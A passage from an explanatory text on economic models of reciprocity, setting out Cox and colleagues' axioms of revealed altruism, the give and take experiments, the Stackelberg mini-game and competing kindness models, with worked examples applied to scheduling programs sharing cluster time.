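*If F and G are both in C and G is more generous than F, then P(G) is more altruistic than P(F).*

In the favour game, B's willingness to pay after Help must therefore be at least as high as after Hold, at every payoff pair. But Hold ends the game, so B makes no later decision that could reveal a lower regard for A. Testing the axiom requires either giving B a decision after Hold or adding another history that leads to the same options.

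Axiom S, for status quo, compares histories that leave the second mover with the same options. Suppose again that G is more generous than F. In the formal statement in their working paper, Cox and colleagues rank the second mover's preferences as follows, from most to least altruistic:

| Set the second mover faces | Most altruistic | Middle | Least altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, the generous set | First mover chose G when F was the status quo | First mover chose G when G was the status quo | First mover had no choice |
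| F, the less generous set | First mover had no choice | First mover chose F when F was the status quo | First mover chose F when G was the status quo |

B responds most strongly to a first mover that overturned the status quo, less strongly to one that upheld it, and least to one that had no choice. This holds for both good and bad treatment. Cox and colleagues trace the intuition back at least to Adam Smith's *Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759).

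Three histories of the favour game leave B choosing between (8, 15) and (10, 14). In the first, A gave up 2 units to help B. In the second, A left in place a standing arrangement that already gave the two agents 8 and 15. In the third, a software fault moved the units. Under Axiom S, B's willingness to pay can't rise from the first history to the second, or from the second to the third. B would violate the axiom by returning the units after the fault but keeping them after A's deliberate help.

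Unlike Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, Axiom S distinguishes between the first two histories and doesn't require B to keep the units after the third. B may return units after a software fault, provided it is at least as willing to return them after a chosen favour. Experiments test the first step of the ranking, from commission to omission, by letting one group give and another take.

### Why the axioms give a direction but no size

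Both rankings use "at least as", so a preference that never changes also satisfies the axioms. The table gives the willingness to pay of four possible versions of B in the three histories. For simplicity, each value is the same at every payoff pair, so B returns when that value is at least 1/2.

| Version of B | A chose to help | A left the arrangement in place | Software fault | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
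| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always keeps |
| Altruistic | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Always returns |
| Reciprocal | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.2 | Returns unless a fault moved the units |
| Mildly reciprocal | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Always keeps |

All four versions of B satisfy Axioms R and S. An observer who saw only what B did couldn't tell the selfish version from the mildly reciprocal one, even though A's conduct more than doubles the reciprocal version's regard for A. The axioms exclude a response in the wrong direction, such as a B that is warmer after the fault than after the favour. Because the selfish version also satisfies them, evidence for reciprocity has to show a shift strictly greater than zero.

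Axiom R gives the direction of the change in B's willingness to give but not its size, which matters most when another effect works in the opposite direction. Suppose that B starts with 10 hours of cluster time and must give up one hour for each hour that A receives. A then makes a choice that raises B's time to 20 hours but requires B to give up four hours for each hour that A receives. The new set is more generous, since B's maximum rises from 10 to 20 hours and A's falls from 10 to 5. Axiom R therefore implies that B becomes more willing to give. But B must now give up four times as much for each hour A receives, and an agent with fixed preferences would respond to that change by keeping more for itself. Cox and colleagues work through an example with these proportions and conclude that the theory does not rule out any choice that B might sensibly make, because it does not determine which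 effect is stronger.

A developer therefore can't build B from the axioms alone, because B also needs a utility function and a rule for how far each kind of treatment changes it. The axioms are more useful for checking an agent that already exists. A tester can present the same options after different histories and look for reversals, without asking the agent what it believes about anyone's expectations. However, the tester must know what A's alternatives were, which gives A something new to misreport, since it could pass off a mean choice as the best it had available.

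### Richer agents may give more anyway

Economists usually assume that preferences are convex. For preferences over an agent's own payoff and another's, this means the agent becomes more willing to give as its own payoff rises and the other's falls, holding its utility constant. A rich agent gives up a unit of payoff more easily than a poor one, especially to someone who has little. Generous acts tend to make the receiver richer relative to the giver, so the receiver gives more even if its preferences stay the same.

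To see this, suppose that after Hold in the favour game, B can also give up 1 unit to bring A 2, which would change (10, 10) to (12, 9). Let B's utility be m·y^θ with θ fixed at 0.4, so A's conduct doesn't affect B's preferences.

- After Hold, keeping gives B a utility of 10 × 10^0.4 = 25.1, and giving yields 9 × 12^0.4 = 24.3. B keeps.
- After Help, keeping gives B 15 × 8^0.4 = 34.5, and returning yields 14 × 10^0.4 = 35.2. B returns.

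For any fixed θ between about 0.31 and 0.58, B gives to A only when A has helped. B does so because the help has left B richer and A poorer, although the pattern looks like reciprocity. B would respond the same way if a software fault had moved the same units, so the important comparison is between A's help and an imposed transfer of the same size.

The investment game has the same problem. Suppose both players start with $10 and the first mover sends s dollars, which the experimenter triples. If s is 2, the first mover has $8 and the second mover has $16. If s is 5, they have $5 and $25. A second mover who wants both players to end up equal returns 2s, which is $4 in the first case and $10 in the second. This person returns more after a larger transfer, but would do the same if chance had produced the same unequal amounts. Cox and colleagues find the same problem in several other standard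 games, including ones about wages and effort and about contributions to a public good.

### Transfers that the experimenters imposed

Cox compared how second movers respond to chosen and imposed transfers, with 32 pairs in the ordinary investment game and 32 in the dictator control. This comparison can separate reciprocity from the effect of wealth. Larger transfers are more generous by the formal definition, because each extra dollar sent raises the second mover's maximum payoff by $3 and the first mover's by $2. Axiom S implies that second movers should return at least as much after a chosen transfer as after an imposed one of the same size.

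In the working paper, Cox and colleagues regress the amount returned on the amount sent, using a method that accounts for returns being limited to between zero and the amount received. They leave out the five pairs in each group in which nothing was transferred, since the second mover had nothing to decide. In the ordinary game, second movers returned an estimated 58 cents more for each extra dollar sent (standard error 22 cents). For imposed transfers, this estimate was 69 cents lower (standard error 32 cents).

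Convex preferences alone could explain the first of these numbers, but they can't explain the second because the two groups faced identical options. The estimates also imply a slope of about −11 cents for imposed transfers, whereas convex preferences should make this slope positive. Wealth therefore had no visible effect on giving here, though with 27 dictators in the regression, a moderate effect could easily be missed.

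Comparisons at a single transfer size give weaker evidence. At $5, with 7 second movers in each group, and at $10, with 13 in each, people returned more when the first mover had chosen the transfer. Comparing average returns gives one-sided p-values of 0.027 and 0.04. A rank-based test, which is less sensitive to a few very large returns, gives 0.058 and 0.10. Each second mover made only one decision, so the experiment compares different people and doesn't show that any individual's preferences changed.

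### An output that is generous in one game and greedy in another

Cox and colleagues used the Stackelberg game to observe the same person under different treatment. In this game, two firms produce the same good. The leader chooses its output first, and the follower sees that output before choosing its own. The price falls as total output rises, and each firm's profit is its output multiplied by 24 − q(L) − q(F), where q(L) is the leader's output and q(F) the follower's. A small output by the leader is generous because it keeps the price up for the follower.

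A selfish follower produces 12 − q(L)/2. Deviating from this output costs the follower a little profit, and it helps the leader if the follower produces less but hurts the leader if the follower produces more. If the follower's willingness to pay at the chosen point is w, its best output differs from the selfish one by −w·q(L)/2, so an observer can calculate w from the output. An observer can't do this in the investment game, because every dollar the second mover returns costs it exactly a dollar.

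The formula also shows why raw outputs can mislead. A follower with w fixed at 0.2 produces 0.6 units less than the selfish amount when the leader produces 6, and 1.2 units less when the leader produces 12. The follower seems to become kinder as the leader becomes greedier, although its regard for the leader hasn't changed.

Cox and colleagues first analysed earlier data from the economists Huck, Müller and Normann, in which 22 followers each met ten leaders in turn. Followers' willingness to pay fell by about 5 cents per dollar for each extra unit the leader produced. They reacted more strongly when the leader produced more than 8 units, the amount each firm would produce if both moved at once and cared only about profit. But a leader who produces more also leaves the follower poorer, so convexity also predicts a fall in willingness to pay.

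Their own experiment, the Stackelberg mini-game, removes this ambiguity. Each leader chose twice between outputs of 6 and 9, and twice between 9 and 12. An output of 9 is the greedy option in the first pair and the generous option in the second, but it leaves the follower with exactly the same choices. Neither wealth nor the shape of the opportunity set can then explain a difference in how the follower responds. These are some of the follower's options when the leader produces 9:

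| Follower's output | Follower's profit | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54 | 81 |
| 7 | 56 | 72 |
| 8 | 56 | 63 |
| 9 | 54 | 54 |

Twenty-four followers each responded to four different leaders, without learning any results in between. A die roll determined which of the four decisions was paid, at 25 cents a point. Leaders chose 9 in 72 of the 96 decisions. When 9 was the greedy option, followers produced 0.34 units more on average than when it was the generous one (standard error 0.14). Their willingness to pay was correspondingly 7.7 cents per dollar lower (standard error 3.1). Both estimates compare decisions made by the same follower.

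The result is good evidence that the rejected alternative changes how people treat the leader, but weaker evidence that they will give up many points to act on the change. Outputs of 7 and 8 both earn the follower 56 points, so a selfish follower could pick either, but the leader gets 9 points fewer if the follower chooses 8. According to the regression, average output rose from roughly 7.8 to 8.1, so much of the shift could be followers moving from 7 to 8 without losing any points.

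The regression also puts average willingness to pay at about −6 cents per dollar when 9 was the generous option and −14 when it was the greedy one. Followers were slightly hostile even to leaders who had chosen the generous option. This is consistent with Axiom R, which only requires that they be less hostile to those leaders than to the ones who chose the greedy option. We can't tell whether the generous choice reduced followers' hostility or the greedy one increased it, because the experimenters never imposed an output of 9 for comparison. Responses to an output of 6 don't help much, since leaders chose it only five times.

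Fixed preferences over payoffs can't explain a systematic difference here, but other theories of reciprocity can. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, choosing 9 is kind when the alternative is 12 and unkind when it is 6. In Levine's model, the leader's choice reveals how altruistic the leader is. The mini-game supports the claim that rejected options matter, but it doesn't show whether followers compare opportunity sets, infer intentions or judge character. The published article adds evidence from the carrot and stick game.

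### Deriving the weight from preferences over strategies

Cox and colleagues assume that B's preferences over payoffs change with its treatment. Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, start further back. Their players have ordinary preferences over outcomes and separate preferences over their own strategies, and the two can disagree. The main conditions on preferences over strategies are:

- Independence: if a player prefers one strategy to another, mixing both with the same third strategy in the same proportion doesn't reverse the preference.
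- Self-interest: if two strategies give the opponent the same utility, the player prefers the one that gives itself more.

Standard game theory requires players to follow their own utility in every case. Here they must do so only when the opponent's utility isn't at stake. Using a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, Segal and Sobel show that player i then ranks strategies by

u(i) + a × u(j),

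where u(i) and u(j) are the two players' expected utilities from outcomes and a is a weight that may be negative. In the 1999 draft, a depends on the opponent's strategy. In the published version, *Tit for tat* (2006), it depends on the players' joint behaviour, which serves as a description of how they expect the game to go. B could therefore put less weight on A's payoff when everyone expects repayment, even though A gives the same help. Revealed altruism doesn't allow for this, because B's opportunity set is the same.

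These conditions don't determine whether the weight a rises or falls after good treatment. Segal and Sobel (2008), in *A Characterization of Intrinsic Reciprocity*, add a ranking of the opponent's behaviour by "niceness" and a condition under which the weight rises exactly when the behaviour is nicer. They don't specify how to rank the behaviour. The 1999 draft suggests using the highest or lowest utility that the opponent's strategy makes available to the player. By either measure, A's help is nicer than holding.

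In the favour game, B has only two options, so its decision shows only whether the weight a is above or below 1/2. Segal and Sobel's approach also treats strategies as complete plans, and they note that extending it to sequential games would require players to have a niceness ranking for every possible history.

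## Generous acts that leave the status quo in place

Under Axiom S, B should regard A at least as highly for giving something up as for leaving a favourable arrangement in place. The Stackelberg mini-game can't test this because it combines the effects of reciprocity and the status quo. In *Status Quo Effects in Fairness Games*, Cox and colleagues separate the two effects by comparing two games with the same final payoffs but different starting points.

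In the Give game, A starts with $15 and B with $5, and A may give B $5. In the Take game, both start with $10, and A may take $5 from B. In both games, A's choice leaves the players at (15, 5) or (10, 10), with A's payoff first. If the result is (15, 5), B can then pay $2 to lower A's payoff by $6. If it is (10, 10), B can instead pay $1 to raise A's payoff by $2.

| A's choice in the Give game | A's choice in the Take game | Payoff pairs left for B (A, B) | B's maximum | A's maximum |
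|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | Take 5 | (15, 5) or (9, 3) | 5 | 15 |
| Give 5 | Take nothing | (10, 10) or (12, 9) | 10 | 12 |

The second row raises B's maximum by 5 and lowers A's by 3, so it meets both conditions for being more generous. Those conditions depend only on what B can choose from, so it is more generous in both games. But A reaches it by an act of commission in the Give game and by an act of omission in the Take game, and the reverse is true of the less generous row.

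### What each model predicts

The final payoffs are the same in both games, so any utility function that depends only on them predicts the same behaviour in both. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, for example, an agent loses α units of utility for each dollar it is behind. B's utility is 5 − 10α at (15, 5) and 3 − 6α at (9, 3), so B punishes A when α is above 1/2, whether A gave, took or did nothing. B never rewards A, because a reward would cost it $1 and leave it $3 behind.

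The starting amounts also drop out of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model. Suppose A expects B to reward the generous choice with probability p and to punish the other choice with probability q. A then expects B to end up with 10 − p after the generous choice and 5 − 2q after the other. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger measure kindness from the average of these two amounts, so the generous choice has kindness K/2 and the other has −K/2, where

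K = 5 − p + 2q.

If we work out B's utilities as we did for the favour game, we find that B rewards the generous choice if YK ≥ 1 and punishes the other choice if YK ≥ 2/3. Punishment has the lower threshold because it costs B 33 cents for each dollar A loses, while a reward costs B 50 cents for each dollar A gains. Neither condition depends on how much each player started with. In a 2012 draft of their paper, Cox and colleagues say that Falk and Fischbacher's model also predicts the same behaviour in both games.

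Axiom S does distinguish the two games. It implies that B should be at least as well disposed towards an A who gave $5 as towards one who declined to take it, and at least as hostile towards an A who took $5 as towards one who declined to give it. Cox and colleagues therefore expect more rewards in the Give game and more punishments in the Take game. However, the test is less strict for their theory than for fixed preferences, because the axioms also allow no difference between the games.

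### What second movers did

The 2012 draft reports two experiments with 274 participants. The 2016 article by Cox and colleagues adds a third, for a total of 416 undergraduates at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Each participant played one of the two games once. Every B wrote down a response to each of A's two possible choices before learning which one A had made, so the researchers have two decisions from nearly every B.

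The experiments differ in how people got their starting money:

- **Random:** the experimenters handed out the amounts at random.
- **Tournament:** participants took a maths quiz on an earlier day. The top quarter earned $15, the middle half $10 and the bottom quarter $5.
- **Target:** participants solved 10, 20 or 30 maths problems on an earlier day for $5, $10 or $15, and the experimenters assigned them to these sessions at random.

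The table shows how many Bs paid to reward or punish A. The p-values are from one-sided Fisher's exact tests. Each is the probability of a gap at least this large in the predicted direction if the two games had the same effect.

| Experiment | Rewarded giving | Rewarded not taking | p | Punished taking | Punished not giving | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12 of 33 (36%) | 2 of 34 (6%) | 0.002 | 14 of 34 (41%) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 0.067 |
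| Tournament | 16 of 35 (46%) | 6 of 35 (17%) | 0.010 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 8 of 35 (23%) | 0.296 |
| Target | 11 of 36 (31%) | 6 of 36 (17%) | 0.133 | 17 of 36 (47%) | 10 of 35 (29%) | 0.084 |
| All three | 39 of 104 (38%) | 14 of 105 (13%) | <0.001 | 42 of 105 (40%) | 25 of 103 (24%) | 0.011 |

All six differences go in the direction Cox and colleagues expected. The evidence on rewards is strong. Across the three experiments, Bs were almost three times as likely to reward A for giving $5 as for not taking it. The evidence on punishments is weaker because only the pooled data show a clear difference. No single experiment shows a difference that is significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the Tournament result could easily be due to chance.

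The Target experiment is important because it avoids two problems with the Tournament. In the Tournament, Bs in the Give game had done badly on the quiz, while those in the Take game had average scores, so the two games compared different kinds of people. The instructions also told Bs in the Give game that A had earned the $15 by scoring in the top quarter, which may have made keeping it seem more justified. In the Target experiment, the gap in rewards is about half as large as in the other two experiments, and Bs' complete plans do not differ significantly between the games (two-sided p = 0.211). The pooled result therefore relies heavily on the first two experiments.

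The draft also reports a test that leaves out every B who neither rewarded nor punished, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the Tournament, the p-value for punishments falls from 0.296 to 0.039, although the number of punishments is unchanged. It falls because the Take game had fewer people who only rewarded, so punishers make up a larger share of those who remain. A difference in rewards alone could produce this result.

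*Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take* (2008), by the psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues, reports a similar asymmetry. In five experiments, people repaid giving in like measure but responded more selfishly to taking, even when the two acts had identical results. Scientific American described an example in which one group of dictators started with $100 and gave some away, while another started with nothing and took part of their partner's $100. Keysar told the magazine that people consider someone who gives them $50 to be more generous than someone who takes $30 of their $100 and leaves them with $70.

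Cox and colleagues mention conflicting evidence from an earlier comparison of trust games, in which second movers behaved alike whether the property was private or common. A later version in which participants had earned their money gave results consistent with Axiom S.

### Could framing select a different equilibrium?

Supporters of belief-based models can reply to these results that the words "give" and "take" may change what people expect, and therefore how kind an act seems. Suppose B's Y is 0.12. If everyone expects B not to punish the less generous choice, K is 5 and YK is 0.6, which is below 2/3, so B doesn't punish. If everyone expects B to punish, K is 7 and YK is 0.84, so B does. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, and the word "take" could lead people to the second.

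In *The framing of games and the psychology of play*, Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2011) provide evidence for the first step of this argument. They presented one-shot public goods games in different ways and found that the presentation changed people's first- and second-order beliefs as well as their contributions. Cox and colleagues accept in their draft that framing might select a different equilibrium, but they object that this reply needs a further theory of which frame leads to which equilibrium, and that nobody, to their knowledge, has proposed one. They concede more in the published article, where they say that any behaviour by B in these games would be consistent with Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, though they don't print the derivation.

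The two conditions for B's behaviour suggest a limit to the reply. Raising K makes B more willing both to punish and to reward. A frame that works only by selecting an equilibrium should therefore move rewards and punishments in the same direction, but the Take game had more punishments and fewer rewards. The model also implies that anyone who rewards the generous choice would punish the other one, because punishment has the lower threshold, yet 40 of the 53 Bs who rewarded did not punish.

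Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model can still fit these choices if B attributes different expectations to A depending on whether A was generous. For example, B might think that a generous A expected no reward, while an A who took the money expected no punishment. Such beliefs would explain how any pattern of choices can be consistent with the model, but they are ruled out in equilibrium, where B's beliefs must be correct and so can't depend on which choice A made. The model also predicts little about these games unless someone measures the beliefs, which Cox and colleagues suggest doing in a future experiment.

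### Could B be protecting its starting money?

Another explanation doesn't require B to judge A's conduct. People often weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, and they may measure both from the amount they started with. In an appendix to the draft, Cox and colleagues show that this wouldn't affect a selfish B, who prefers the higher payoff whatever it is measured from.

But it could affect a B with a fixed concern for A. After A gives $5, B has $10, up from $5, so a $1 reward only reduces B's gain. After A declines to take $5, B still has the $10 it started with, so the same reward is a loss. B would then reward more often in the Give game, even if it didn't care how A had behaved. If each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before, spending $2 on punishment hurts B less after A has taken $5 than when B still has all its starting money. A B with a fixed dislike of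 being behind would then punish more often in the Take game.

To separate this explanation from Axiom S, experimenters could run a version in which chance decides whether the $5 moves. If B cares only about its losses and gains, it would respond just as it does to A's choice. Under Axiom S, B's response should be weakest when A had no choice. Cox's investment game experiment included such a control, but the give and take experiments don't. The give and take experiments show that the starting point matters to second movers, but it is less certain that this is because of how second movers judge the first mover.

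The missing control also makes it hard to tell whether Bs were responding to A's restraint. Thirteen percent of Bs rewarded A after A did not take the money. Some may have been grateful, but others may simply have liked giving up $1 so that someone else could have $2.

### What fixes the status quo

Axiom S takes the status quo as given, so Cox and colleagues had to create one in their experiments. They used the starting amounts, the wording of the choices and, in two of the experiments, a sense that people had earned their money. The status quo could also be what happens if nobody acts, or what people normally do. The experiments provide more evidence about some of these possibilities than others.

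The two games show that a first mover's choice can count as an omission even if making it requires an action. In each, the first mover, A, had to circle one of two statements on a form, and anyone who circled neither received only the show-up fee. Choosing "no change" therefore took as much action as choosing "give" or "take", but it left the current allocation as it was. This matters because default options can have effects of their own. Cox and colleagues cite Gärtner and Sandberg, who found no bias towards omission in choices that affect others and argued that much of the apparent bias comes from a preference for default options.

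The experiments can't separate the effect of the starting amounts from that of the labels, because A always saw the word "give" when starting with $15 and "take" when starting with $10. Labels alone can change behaviour in other games. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game* describes several studies in which people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma called a "community game" than in one called a "Wall Street game" or "stock market game". A cleaner test would keep the starting amounts fixed and change only the words describing the transfer.

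Earning the money made no detectable difference to Bs' plans. Comparing the plans across the three experiments gives p-values between 0.488 and 0.897, although with about 35 people in each group, these tests could miss a moderate effect. When the starting money was random, 13 people only punished taking and one both punished taking and rewarded restraint, according to a table in the 2012 draft. The draft's text mistakenly gives 13 as the number who did both, and so claims that people were much more likely to do both when the money was random.

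First movers, by contrast, cared a great deal about who had earned what. The table shows how many As made the generous choice.

| Experiment | Gave 5 in the Give game | Took nothing in the Take game |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21 of 33 (64%) | 8 of 34 (24%) |
| Tournament | 12 of 35 (34%) | 23 of 35 (66%) |
| Target | 10 of 36 (28%) | 18 of 36 (50%) |

A players often gave windfall money away and also often took it, but they mostly left earned money where it was. Generosity didn't pay in either game. Given what B players did, an A player would have earned about $13.50 on average by giving nothing and $10.75 by giving $5. In the Take game, the averages were $12.60 for taking and $10.27 for leaving the money alone.

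If Bs judged A against usual conduct, leaving the money alone should have seemed especially generous in the Random experiment, where 26 of 34 As took it. Yet only 2 of 34 Bs rewarded this restraint, compared with 6 of 35 in the Tournament, where most As left the money alone. This is only weak evidence against usual conduct as the baseline, because the Bs never saw how other As behaved and the experimenters didn't ask the Bs what they expected.

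### Choosing a default for a software agent

Cox and colleagues studied people, so applying Axiom S to programs is an inference. A program that follows the axiom needs a rule for deciding what the status quo is, and at least three rules are plausible. The status quo could be whatever happens if A sends no command (the no-op), the current allocation, or what A usually does.

Suppose A and B's scheduling programs have a lease that gives A 8 units and B 15. The lease expires at midnight unless A sends a command to renew it, and if it expires, both programs go back to 10 units. A renews it. As in the favour game, B can now keep its 15 units or give up 1 to bring A 2, so it returns the favour if its willingness to pay is at least 1/2. Let B's willingness to pay be 0.6 after a generous act of commission and 0.4 after a generous act of omission.

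| B's rule for the status quo | Status quo (A, B) | What renewing counts as | B's willingness to pay | B's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | (10, 10) | Commission | 0.6 | Returns |
| Current allocation | (8, 15) | Omission | 0.4 | Keeps |
| Usual conduct, if A normally renews | (8, 15) | Omission | 0.4 | Keeps |
| Usual conduct, if A normally lets leases lapse | (10, 10) | Commission | 0.6 | Returns |

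A sends the same command and B faces the same payoffs in every row. B's response changes only because its designer defined the status quo differently. A program built on Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model would respond the same way in all four cases if its beliefs about A's expectations were also the same.

The no-op rule is the easiest to implement, since a program can usually work out what would happen without a command. It is also easy to exploit if A can choose the terms of the lease. A could replace a permanent lease with one that expires every night, then collect a favour each time it renews. When A wants the units back, it can let the lease lapse, which counts as an omission and provokes a weaker response than cancelling would. Using the current allocation instead closes this loophole and is closer to what the experiments varied. But B would then treat a lapse as an act of commission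 by A, even if A's program had crashed before it could renew. B would need to check whether A could have renewed the lease before holding the lapse against it.

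## Generous acts that cost the giver nothing

Some of A's time on the cluster may expire if nobody uses it. A loses nothing by giving that time to B, and gains if its company earns a credit for keeping the cluster busy. In the favour game, c is then zero or negative. B still receives 5 units, and can still give up 1 unit so that A receives 2.

| Cost of helping | Hold (A, B) | Help, then Keep | Help, then Return |
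|---|---|---|---|
| c = 2 | (10, 10) | (8, 15) | (10, 14) |
| c = 0 | (10, 10) | (10, 15) | (12, 14) |
| c = −2 | (10, 10) | (12, 15) | (14, 14) |
| c = −4 | (10, 10) | (14, 15) | (16, 14) |

A selfish B keeps in every row, and a B that always puts a weight of more than 1/2 on A's payoff returns in every row. In both cases, B's choice doesn't depend on why A helped. But A's reasons may well change from row to row. A selfish A that expects nothing back holds when c = 2 but helps when c is negative, so helping when c is negative doesn't show that A wanted to benefit B. Models of reciprocity differ on how much this should matter to B.

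### A jump at zero cost

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger measure kindness by what A could have given B, so A's cost doesn't directly affect the measure. For any positive c, the kindness of Help is (5 − p)/2, where p is again the probability that A assigns to repayment. If Y is at least 1/4, B therefore repays whether the help cost A 2 units or 0.01.

At c = 0 the prediction changes abruptly. Helping leaves A with 10 and B with 15, or A with 12 and B with 14, while holding leaves each of them with 10. Hold is therefore inefficient and no longer counts towards the lower end of B's reference payoff, which rises to 15 − p, exactly what Help gives B. The kindness of Help falls from at least 2 to zero, so B keeps, no matter how much it cares about reciprocity. The same is true for every negative c. The revised filter that Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger proposed in 2018 also excludes Hold here, because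 helping never leaves A with less than 10 and sometimes leaves it with more.

Refusing to help also becomes more unkind when helping no longer lowers A's payoff. The kindness of Hold falls from −(5 − p)/2 to −(5 − p). B can't respond to this in the favour game because Hold ends the game, but if B could punish A, it would do so at a lower value of Y.

A could exploit the jump by agreeing to a fee that benefits neither agent. Suppose Y is 1/2. If help is free, B keeps and A ends up with 10. If the cluster charges A 0.01 for each transfer, B returns and A ends up with 11.99. The fee has to be unavoidable, because a free way of giving B the same 5 units would make Hold inefficient again.

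Where the jump occurs also depends on what B could do after Hold. Suppose B could also give up 1 unit to bring A 2 after Hold, turning (10, 10) into (12, 9). If B rewarded Hold and kept after Help, A would get 12 from holding and only 10 from free help. Hold is then efficient at c = 0, the kindness of Help is (5 − p)/2 again, and a B with Y of at least 1/4 returns. The jump moves to c = −2, where helping gives A at least 12. Whether B is grateful for free help therefore depends on an option that B would never use in equilibrium, since Hold is the unkind choice.

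### Regard that falls gradually with the cost

Falk and Fischbacher compare B's expected payoff with A's, so A's cost matters directly. After Help the difference is

(15 − p) − (10 − c + 2p) = 5 + c − 3p.

The intention factor is 1 as long as this difference isn't negative, because A could have left B with less by holding. Each one-unit reduction in the cost of helping makes the help one unit less kind, with no sudden change when the cost reaches zero.

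In this model, B responds to kindness by trying to give A more than A expected. Returning gives A 2 units more than keeping, whatever A expected. If B values each unit of A's gain at ρ times A's kindness, B is certain to return when 2ρ(2 + c) ≥ 1. The smallest ρ that meets this condition is 1/8 at c = 2, 1/4 at c = 0 and 1/2 at c = −1. At c = −2, an A that is sure of repayment expects both agents to end up with 14, so its help isn't kind.

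Kindness falls here because A ends up richer, which isn't quite the same as A giving up less. If A had started with 8 units instead of 10, free help would lead to (8, 15) or (10, 14), the same outcomes as help costing 2 units in the original game. Falk and Fischbacher's model assigns both acts the same kindness. Their questionnaire can't show whether people would agree. They asked 111 students in Zurich to rate divisions of 10 Swiss francs from −100 to +100, and an offer of 8 francs averaged +62 while an offer of 2 averaged −72. But every franc for the receiver came from the divider, so larger gifts also cost the divider more.

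In Levine's 1998 model, the cost matters because it affects what B can learn about A. Each agent has a fixed coefficient of altruism, a, between −1 and 1, with negative values for spite. Agent i's utility is

u(i) + [(a(i) + λa(j))/(1 + λ)] × u(j),

where u(i) and u(j) are the material payoffs and λ, between 0 and 1, is the importance that i attaches to j's character. If λ is zero, i simply has a fixed concern for j. B can't observe A's coefficient, so it uses its best estimate given what A has done.

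In a simplified version, suppose that B starts out thinking every value of a(A) between −1 and 1 equally likely, and that A expects nothing back and values each unit B receives at a(A). A then helps when 5a(A) is at least c. With c = 2, A helps only if a(A) is 0.4 or more, so B's estimate of a(A) is 0.7 after Help (the midpoint between 0.4 and 1) and −0.3 after Hold (the midpoint between −1 and 0.4). With c = 0, the two estimates are 0.5 and −0.5. A lower cost therefore makes helping weaker evidence of goodwill and refusing stronger evidence of ill will.

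With λ = 1/2, B returns a favour if its own coefficient is at least 0.5 − c/20. This threshold is 0.4 when help costs 2 units and 0.5 when it is free, so the difference in cost changes B's response only if B's coefficient lies between those values. The cost can matter more when A refuses to help. If B's coefficient is 0.2, B puts a weight of about +0.03 on A's payoff after A refuses costly help, and about −0.03 after A refuses free help. Both weights are small, but the negative one means that B would prefer A to lose.

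If A expects repayment, B learns even less from its help. If A is sure of getting 2 units back, it helps at c = 2 as long as its coefficient isn't negative, so B's estimate drops from 0.7 to 0.5. At c = −2 even the most spiteful A would help, so B learns nothing.

### Help that benefits the giver more

Revealed altruism sets the limit at a different cost, c = −3. Under Help, B can get at most 15 and A at most 12 − c. Compared with Hold, B's maximum rises by 5 and A's by 2 − c, so Help is more generous as long as c is at least −3. Below −3, Help is self-serving generosity and the theory doesn't rank the two choices. Axiom R then allows B's regard for A to move in either direction.

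A's maximum includes whatever B might choose to give it. Suppose help is free but Return brings A 6 units instead of 2. A's maximum rises by 6, so the help counts as self-serving, although A gains nothing unless B chooses Return. By this measure, A's help becomes less generous as the amount B can do for A increases.

Woods and Servátka (2016) explain in *Nice to You, Nicer to Me* that Cox and colleagues drew their evidence for this condition from a game with the same feature. The first mover divides $2.40 and must give the second mover at least 40 cents. In one version, the second mover can spend a cent to take 5 cents from the first mover. In another, she can also spend a cent to give him 5. When she can only punish, sharing 10 cents more lowers the first mover's maximum by 10 cents. When she can also reward him, it raises his maximum by 40 cents, which makes sharing self-serving. Cox and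 colleagues found statistical support for a weaker response in the self-serving case. Woods and Servátka object that the two versions also give the second mover different options, and that people in experiments may simply want to do something.

Axiom R compares only the choices that A has within one game, so it implies nothing about whether B should be warmer in a game where helping lowers A's payoff by 2 units than in one where it doesn't. If A could choose between the two kinds of help, the kind that lowers A's payoff would count as more generous, because B's maximum payoff is 15 either way and A's is 2 units lower. B would then have to be at least as well disposed towards an A that had thrown away 2 units for no reason as towards one that hadn't, which is the same flaw that allows pure waste to count as generosity.

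The table applies all four models to the favour game. The two kindness columns assume A is sure of repayment, and the last column uses the simplified version of Levine's model in which A expects nothing back.

| Cost | Kindness of Help (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger) | Kindness of Help (Falk and Fischbacher) | Help compared with Hold (revealed altruism) | B's estimate of A's altruism (Levine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
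| 2 | 2 | 4 | More generous | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | More generous | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | More generous | 0.3 |
| −4 | 0 | Slightly negative | Unranked | 0.1 |

### The paradox of trust

Even an agent that gives something up to help another can benefit if the other is sure to repay it. *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory* (Isoni and Sugden, 2018) shows that this is a problem for models based on kindness. In the paper's game, the first mover can hold, which leaves both players with 0, or send. If he sends, the second mover can keep, which gives him −1 and her 3, or return, which gives them 1 each.

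Isoni and Sugden describe a situation in which the first mover is certain to send, the second mover is certain to return, and both know this. But if the second mover faced the same two options without any move by the first mover, she would sometimes take the 3, so her decision to return is a response to his trust. Isoni and Sugden consider this a natural picture of reciprocity and ask which models allow it as an equilibrium.

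Rabin's model doesn't count a generous act as kind if the giver expects to lose nothing by it. A first mover who is sure of repayment expects to choose between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is better for both players, choosing it isn't kind. The second mover then has nothing to reciprocate and keeps instead of repaying, so the first mover was wrong to expect repayment. In the favour game, Rabin's definition excludes Hold whenever 2p is at least c. This requires p = 1 when c = 2, but only p ≥ 1/2 when c = 1. When c = 0 the condition always holds, so A's help is never kind.

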